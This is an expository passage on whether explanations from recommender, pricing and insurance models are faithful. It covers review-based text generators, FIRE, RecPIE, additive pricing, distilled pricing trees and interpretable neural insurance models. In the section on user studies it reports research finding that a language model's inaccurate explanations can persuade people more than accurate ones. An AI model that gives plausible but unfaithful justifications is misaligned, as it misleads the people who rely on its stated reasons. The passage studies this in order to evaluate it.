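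Most of the statements could still be true despite the low precision. The sweater may well be warm even if the reviewer didn't mention it. The systems also had to guess which four or five points a particular customer would raise, which is difficult even with perfect knowledge of the product.

The figures also depend on the judge. Kabongo and Guigue repeated the test with a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. With that judge, precision for toys was only 5 to 9 per cent, and XRec fell from a close second to fifth. XRec uses Llama 2, a language model from 2023, so newer systems may do better.

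High precision would not have shown that the explanations were faithful either. If a recommender chose the sweater because buyers of a certain scarf also bought it, an explanation based on its cute design could match the review perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the recommendation.

Xie and colleagues had come closer to testing the systems themselves in 2022. They took reviews with four or five stars, used software to rewrite them as negative, and checked which version each system assigned a higher probability. A system whose text reflects its reasons for a high rating should favour the positive version. Random guessing would favour it half the time. Across three datasets, PETER favoured it 47 to 60 per cent of the time, NRT 43 to 56 per cent, and PEPLER 21 to 70 per cent.

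Yet the tone of the generated texts generally matched the predicted ratings, so a text can sound right for a rating without being firmly connected to it. The test is not conclusive, because a version's wording may also affect the result. Passing the test also would not show that the system had used the reason given in the text.

### Turning SHAP values into sentences

Sani and colleagues developed FIRE to base the text on the model instead of on reviews. It works in four steps:

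1. A language model extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews, and software groups similar ones into themes such as "gym".
2. For each theme, FIRE records how often it occurs in the reviews and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. If 20 reviews of a hotel mention its gym and give an average of 4 stars, the two numbers are 20 and 80.
3. Boosted trees use these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative.
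4. SHAP finds the numbers that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model writes an explanation from the themes they belong to.

The explanation might be that a guest will enjoy the hotel because it has a well-equipped gym and the guest cares about exercise. Starting from SHAP values is better than imitating a review, because SHAP is at least applied to the model that made the prediction. But the SHAP value doesn't fully support this explanation. The trees received a count of gym mentions, which tends to be higher for popular hotels because they have more reviews. If the trees used the count as a sign of popularity, the SHAP value could be correct and the explanation still misleading.

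FIRE also selects themes by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so it can include themes that count against the prediction. The language model needs the signs of the SHAP values to avoid presenting those themes as reasons for the prediction.

The FIRE paper reports that FIRE improves on recent systems in faithfulness, among other qualities. It first describes a faithful explanation as one based on the model's actual decision logic, but its detailed criteria only require the tone of the text to match the predicted rating. If the model predicts a positive rating because of the gym and the text praises the pool instead, the text still passes because its tone is positive. A deletion test on the gym and pool values would show which of them affected the tree model's prediction.

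FIRE's explanations also apply only to its own boosted trees. If a travel site ranked hotels with matrix factorisation but took its explanations from FIRE, those explanations would describe a model that hadn't produced the ranking.

### Explanations that feed back into the recommender

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) describes RecPIE, a system that recommends places on Google Maps and uses explanations as an input to its predictions. A language model explains why a person might like a place, given the places they have visited, and is rewarded in training when its text makes the prediction more accurate. RecPIE's predictions were 1.7 to 3.6 per cent better than those of the best of 21 other systems, depending on the measure. In a study with 566 people, participants preferred its explanations 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the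 most popular alternative.

The text therefore exists before the prediction and can influence it, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the accuracy gain shows only that something in the text is useful to the recommender, and this may differ from what a person understands the text to mean. For example, if a text is enthusiastic about art, the prediction might depend on the enthusiasm alone. The participants' preferences are evidence that the explanations are plausible. Wang, Li and Chen also found that the explanations covered more of the reasons that people themselves gave, but this is evidence about the people, not the recommender.

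The paper also reports evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. A deletion test can check this claim. If the explanation for an art gallery names two museums and a concert hall, deleting the visits to them should change the prediction more than deleting three other visits.

The test has to compare visits of similar age, because recommenders can rely heavily on the latest item, as Kozaki and colleagues found for SASRec. Otherwise, an explanation could pass the test just by naming recent visits. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the old explanation or generate a new one after the deletion, because RecPIE's prediction depends on both the explanation and the visits.

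### What user studies have measured

Leng and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,363 people answered questions about a restaurant recommendation on behalf of their closest friend. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one based on similar restaurants, friends' tastes, SHAP values, or MG-GAT's own attention weights and features. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the explanation helps the friend understand what the recommendation is based on. The MG-GAT explanation had the highest average ratings for relevance, transparency, trust and persuasiveness.

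Participants had no way to check what the recommendation was based on, so their transparency ratings measure how well they felt they understood it. The materials may also have favoured MG-GAT. In one scenario, participants first read that the friend had liked two restaurants with chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, suitable for lunch or dinner. The MG-GAT explanation repeated all of these features, while the SHAP explanation mostly named others, such as free WiFi and a lively bar. The full version of MG-GAT also generates several texts and has language models score them for six qualities, including trust, transparency and persuasiveness. Participants then rated the explanations on the same six qualities.

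Maes and colleagues cite an online experiment by Danry and colleagues in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could persuade people more than accurate and honest ones. They attribute this to language models' ability to give logically coherent justifications for incorrect information. The experiment did not test whether people could recognise a recommender's real reasons.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to tell faithful from unfaithful explanations of recommendations or prices. Such a study could show participants two explanations of the same recommendation, similar in length and style, only one of which passes a deletion test. Participants would probably do little better than guessing, because they couldn't tell from the wording which explanation passed.

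People could do better if they could experiment with the system. Leng and colleagues did not measure scrutability, because doing so requires a system in which users can change their inferred preferences and see whether the recommendations change accordingly. With such controls, a bookshop customer could discover that the gardening manual's place depends on the phone charger and not on the book about roses.

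## Models whose explanation is the calculation itself

A bookshop can give customers the real reasons for its recommendations by using a recommender that adds up a few terms and showing them those terms. Because the explanation is the calculation itself, it cannot misdescribe the model the way a surrogate or an attention map can. Researchers have built pricing systems, insurance models and recommenders this way.

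### Rudin's argument

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Her main reason, as Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) recount in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, was that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the black box and may therefore misrepresent how it reaches its output. If a surrogate matched the black box on every input, this objection would not apply, but a company could then use the surrogate instead.

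Rudin argued that interpretable models can predict about as accurately as complex ones if the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful, contrary to the usual objection that a model simple enough to read will be less accurate. People can also find faults in interpretable models more easily, and fixing those faults may improve accuracy further. Insurers, whose records contain ages and car types, meet her condition about features better than recommenders, where a single purchase often means little on its own.

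Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is. Even when a price has only three terms, a customer who cannot see them cannot tell how it was calculated.

### Prices as sums of attribute prices

ADEPT, a pricing system that Sethuraman proposes for markets with many similar products, gives each attribute its own price. The price of product i is

pᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼθⱼ

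where uᵢⱼ is the amount of attribute j in the product and θⱼ is the attribute's price. In one simulated market, storage costs 14.69, a camera 17.78 and a display 24.30. A phone with storage and a camera therefore costs 32.47, and one with a camera and a display costs 42.08. The difference of 9.61 is the price of the display minus the price of the storage.

Anyone can check such an explanation by adding up its parts. In one row of the paper's tables, the attribute prices of 4.78 and 5.71 add up to 10.49, but the phone price is listed as 16.98, probably because of a misprint.

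Sethuraman assumes that demand for a product falls as its own price rises, and rises when similar products become more expensive. ADEPT does not estimate this relationship. Instead, it repeats four steps:

1. It adds a small random change to the attribute prices.
2. It charges the resulting product prices and records the revenue.
3. It moves the attribute prices in the direction of the random change, and moves them further if revenue was high.
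4. It brings any attribute price that has left its permitted range back to the limit.

A single step can go the wrong way, but over many rounds the steps tend to move prices towards higher revenue. Every price includes a small random change, made as an experiment. If the camera's current price is 17.78 and the random change is +0.40, the customer pays 18.18. The sum is still exact, although the last 0.40 is there only because of the experiment.

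The terms also don't show why an attribute has its price. In another simulation, storage, camera and display had equal baseline demand, and weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 in the demand formula. Sethuraman describes these weights as the attributes' importance, yet the display had the smallest weight and the highest price, 13.50 compared with 8.94 for storage. This is because a larger weight makes demand more sensitive to price, which lowers the best price. A manager could wrongly take the 13.50 as evidence that customers wanted displays most.

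Sethuraman proves a limit on ADEPT's regret, which is the revenue it loses compared with the best fixed attribute prices chosen in hindsight. With d attributes and T rounds, the expected total loss is at most a constant times √d · T^(3/4), so halving the limit on the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof compares ADEPT only with other additive prices, so it does not show how much revenue a seller loses by requiring prices to be sums.

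The experiments do not measure that loss either, because none of them included a black-box pricing model. In simulated markets with 60 products and six attributes, ADEPT had lower regret than two general-purpose learning methods over 50,000 rounds, whether demand stayed stable, drifted or changed suddenly. It also did better when demand violated one of the model's assumptions.

Sethuraman used real data only to check whether existing prices resemble sums. For 39,021 grocery products, a weighted sum of product categories and manufacturers accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in prices. This is evidence about how shops already price their goods, but it doesn't show whether additive prices would earn more.

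### A tree that sets the price

A seller can also use a black box to design a simple price rule and then stop using the black box. Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2021), in *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, train a black-box model to predict the probability that a customer will buy at each price. They then build a decision tree, which sorts customers into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and charges each group one price. For a group S, the method chooses the price p with the highest predicted revenue:

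R(S) = maxₚ Σ p · f(xᵢ, p)

Here f is the black box's predicted probability that customer i buys, and the sum is over all customers in the group. At each step, the method tries every question that could split the group and keeps the one that gives the two new groups the highest combined revenue.

This differs from fitting a surrogate tree to the black box's prices, because the tree that best imitates the prices can earn less than one built for revenue. Suppose half of all customers will pay up to €10, the other half will pay up to €12, and the shop can charge only one price. The tree that best imitates the ideal prices charges their average, €11. It loses every €10 customer and earns €5.50 per customer across all customers. A tree built for revenue charges €10 and earns €10 per customer.

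Once the shop charges the tree's prices, a shopper's answers to the tree's questions determine the price exactly. In an example for strawberries, a single man with an income below $125,000 pays $1.99, while an older shopper with children and a higher income pays $2.99. If an insurer instead sets its prices with a black box and only displays a surrogate tariff, the tariff only approximates the pricing. The shop's tree still doesn't explain why $1.99 is the best price for its group. That reason lies in the black box's predictions, which still need checking.

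In six simulated markets, Biggs and colleagues compared the tree's revenue with the best possible revenue. The average loss was between 2 and 7 per cent in five of them. It was 27 per cent in the sixth, where each customer had 20 features and the response to price depended on a weighted sum of five. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate such a sum. Some of the loss comes from errors in the black box rather than from the tree's simplicity.

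For one market, the researchers also reported what the black box earned when it set a separate price for each customer:

| Average number of groups in the tree | Tree's revenue | Black box's revenue | Best possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.49 |
| 25 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| 64 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.49 |
| 120 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.49 |

A tree with about five prices earned almost as much as the black box, and the larger trees earned slightly more. These differences are about as large as the statistical error, so using the readable rule did not measurably reduce earnings in this market.

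The evidence from real shops is weaker. Biggs and colleagues predict that suitably chosen trees would raise revenue per shopper by 67 per cent for strawberries and 22 per cent for milk. No shopper paid these prices, so a second black-box model, trained on the other half of the data, estimated the sales. Shoppers bought strawberries on only 3,373 of 102,080 trips, and the researchers had to infer the price on the others. The estimates also assume that the records include everything that affected both prices and demand. That assumption did not hold for the hotel that raised its prices on busy nights.

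The method also suits sellers who must publish their rules. Biggs and colleagues worked with an airline that files its fare rules with a distribution company. The black-box model used 65 features, while the trees used six and applied at most four tests.

### Insurance networks with visible terms

Insurers already have a readable model in the generalised linear model, which gives each input a fixed coefficient. LocalGLMnet, which Richman and Wüthrich (2021) introduced in *LocalGLMnet*, keeps the sum but lets a neural network choose the coefficients for each customer:

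g(prediction) = β₀ + β₁(x)x₁ + … + βₚ(x)xₚ

In insurance, g is usually a logarithm, so the terms act like the factors in a tariff. Every coefficient can depend on all the customer's inputs, which lets the model represent interactions. Richman and Wüthrich compare the terms to Shapley values, but the model computes these terms as part of its prediction.

Laub and colleagues restrict the network more tightly. Their Actuarial Neural Additive Model (Actuarial NAM) uses one small network for each input and one for each selected pair of inputs, then adds up their outputs. An actuary can therefore draw each input's effect as a curve and each pair's effect as a heat map. The insurer can also require an effect to run in one direction so that, for example, a worse claims record never lowers the predicted number of claims.

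They compared both designs with black boxes on simulated claims and on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. The table shows the negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Model | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise | Belgian policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 2.64 | 5.17 | 0.3803 |
| LocalGLMnet | 2.10 | 4.72 | 0.3797 |
| Actuarial NAM | 1.65 | 4.25 | 0.3788 |
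| Boosted trees (black box) | 1.72 | 4.57 | 0.3798 |
| Neural network (black box) | 2.16 | 4.86 | 0.3795 |

The Actuarial NAM did best in every column, which supports Rudin's claim for insurance data. The simulations favoured it because Laub and colleagues generated the claims from a sum of single and paired effects, the form their model assumes. The Belgian data provide a fairer test, but the result comes from a single training-test split, and the scores of all the models in the table differ by less than half a per cent. LocalGLMnet was about as accurate as the black boxes on the Belgian policies but clearly less accurate than boosted trees on the simulated ones.

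### Several ways to write the same sum

Terms that add up to the prediction can still mislead. Suppose an insurer's model adds €60 for drivers under 25 with a powerful car, and nothing for either condition alone. Half of its customers are under 25, and half of each age group have powerful cars. A driver who meets both conditions could see any of these explanations:

| How the model writes the €60 | Constant | Age | Car | Age and car together |
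|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on age that depends on the car | €0 | €60 | €0 | – |
| Coefficient on the car that depends on age | €0 | €0 | €60 | – |
| Separate term for the pair | €0 | €0 | €0 | €60 |
| Separate terms that each average zero | €15 | €15 | €15 | €15 |

All four versions give every customer the same price. LocalGLMnet could learn either of the top two, or a stranger one. For example, adding 1,000 · x₂ to the coefficient of x₁ and subtracting 1,000 · x₁ from the coefficient of x₂ changes both terms but leaves every prediction the same. Each version's terms correctly show how its own model computes the price, so they are faithful to the internal calculation, but they do not uniquely determine how much the driver's age matters.

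Laub and colleagues deal with this by requiring each effect to average zero over the customers, and by penalising overlap between single-input effects and pair effects. This produces the amounts in the last row of the table. The convention is reasonable, but the result depends on the insurer's mix of customers. If fewer of them were under 25, the four amounts would change, although the driver's price would not.

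Coefficients that vary can also give the wrong direction. Suppose a model of LocalGLMnet's form has no constant, takes only the driver's age, and predicts costs in euros. The cost is €300 at age 50 and falls by €20 a year. The coefficient at 50 must then be 300/50 = €6 per year of age, which suggests that getting older raises the cost. At 51 the cost is €280, because the coefficient has fallen to about €5.49. The full slope for input j is

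βⱼ(x) + Σₖ xₖ · ∂βₖ/∂xⱼ

and the displayed coefficient is only its first part.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data*, proposed a similar design, in which one network generates a separate linear model for each input. They wrote that it keeps the accuracy of black-box networks while offering "free-lunch explainability". *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) identifies flaws in the interpretability of such networks and adds a training penalty to correct them. The penalty also improved accuracy.

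### Adding up a user's history

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, designed a network whose score is a sum over short segments of a sequence. For each segment k, the network computes two lists of numbers. Zₖ records how often the segment's values fall into each of several ranges, and Qₖ contains features that the network has learned. The score for a class is

score = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼZₖᵢQₖⱼ

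where the weights wᵢⱼ are the same for every segment. The inner sum is segment k's exact contribution. In a recommender, a segment can be a single purchase or film.

TimeSliver does not display these contributions. It separates positive from negative parts, divides each part by the largest value that any segment has for the same component (a pair of i and j), and only then adds up the components. Suppose a customer has bought a tent and a stove, and the model has two components with weights of 1:

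| Purchase | Component 1 | Component 2 | Exact contribution | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Stove | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

The tent contributes almost twice as much as the stove but gets a lower displayed score, because the division makes the tiny second component count as much as the first. The developers chose this scaling because the scores then identified the important moments in simulated data slightly better. They show that the displayed scores add up to the model's score only if the scaling is removed and all contributions have the same sign. TimeSliver's explanations are therefore a separate calculation that needs testing like any post-hoc method, although they did well in the Capital One benchmark.

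On 26 standard datasets of sensor, sound and movement data, TimeSliver's average accuracy was 75.6 per cent, slightly above the best competitor's 74.3 per cent. It did worse on some tasks, such as classifying sleep stages from brain signals, where it reached 72 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for a convolutional network.

The results for recommenders also depend on the task. In Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, TimeSliver predicted whether users would keep watching a short video about as well as the convolutional network did. When the task was to predict the next film on MovieLens, its ranking quality (NDCG for the top ten) was 0.367, which is 11 per cent lower than the convolutional network's 0.411 and 15 per cent lower than BERT4Rec's 0.431. The benchmark does not separate two possible causes: adding up films separately may miss combinations that matter, and TimeSliver had only 26,000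 parameters there, while the other networks had between 241,000 and 748,000.

### Retraining and long sums

Even when the explanation is the calculation itself, retraining can shift weight between correlated features. In the insurer's parking example, it could move the €10 from street parking to the lack of a garage, because the two always occur together. A customer whose premium has not changed would then see a different reason for it, although both explanations would exactly match the calculations behind them. The change is more visible in a model that selects only a few inputs, because one of the two features may disappear from the explanation.

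Laub and colleagues reduce this problem when choosing which inputs to keep by training ten networks and averaging each input's importance, since networks trained from different starting parameters can vary widely. But the premium comes from a single final network, whose terms can still vary with the starting parameters. Importance also moved between terms when they added terms for pairs of inputs to the Belgian model. Latitude and longitude mattered less separately once the model had a term for location.

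Some sums are too long for an auditor to take in at once. Sethuraman's grocery model, for example, has 2,357 coefficients. But each product belongs to one category, one subcategory and one manufacturer, so a customer needs only three coefficients and a constant to check a price. Similarly, each customer follows only one path through a tree with 120 groups.

Explanations based on purchase histories are hard to shorten, because every item can contribute to the score. Suppose a recommender adds up 1,000 past interactions to reach a score of 5.00, and the three largest terms are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A page that showed only those three would account for 0.45, or 9 per cent of the score. The full sum is exact, but the customer sees only part of it, and removing those three interactions might not change the recommendation.
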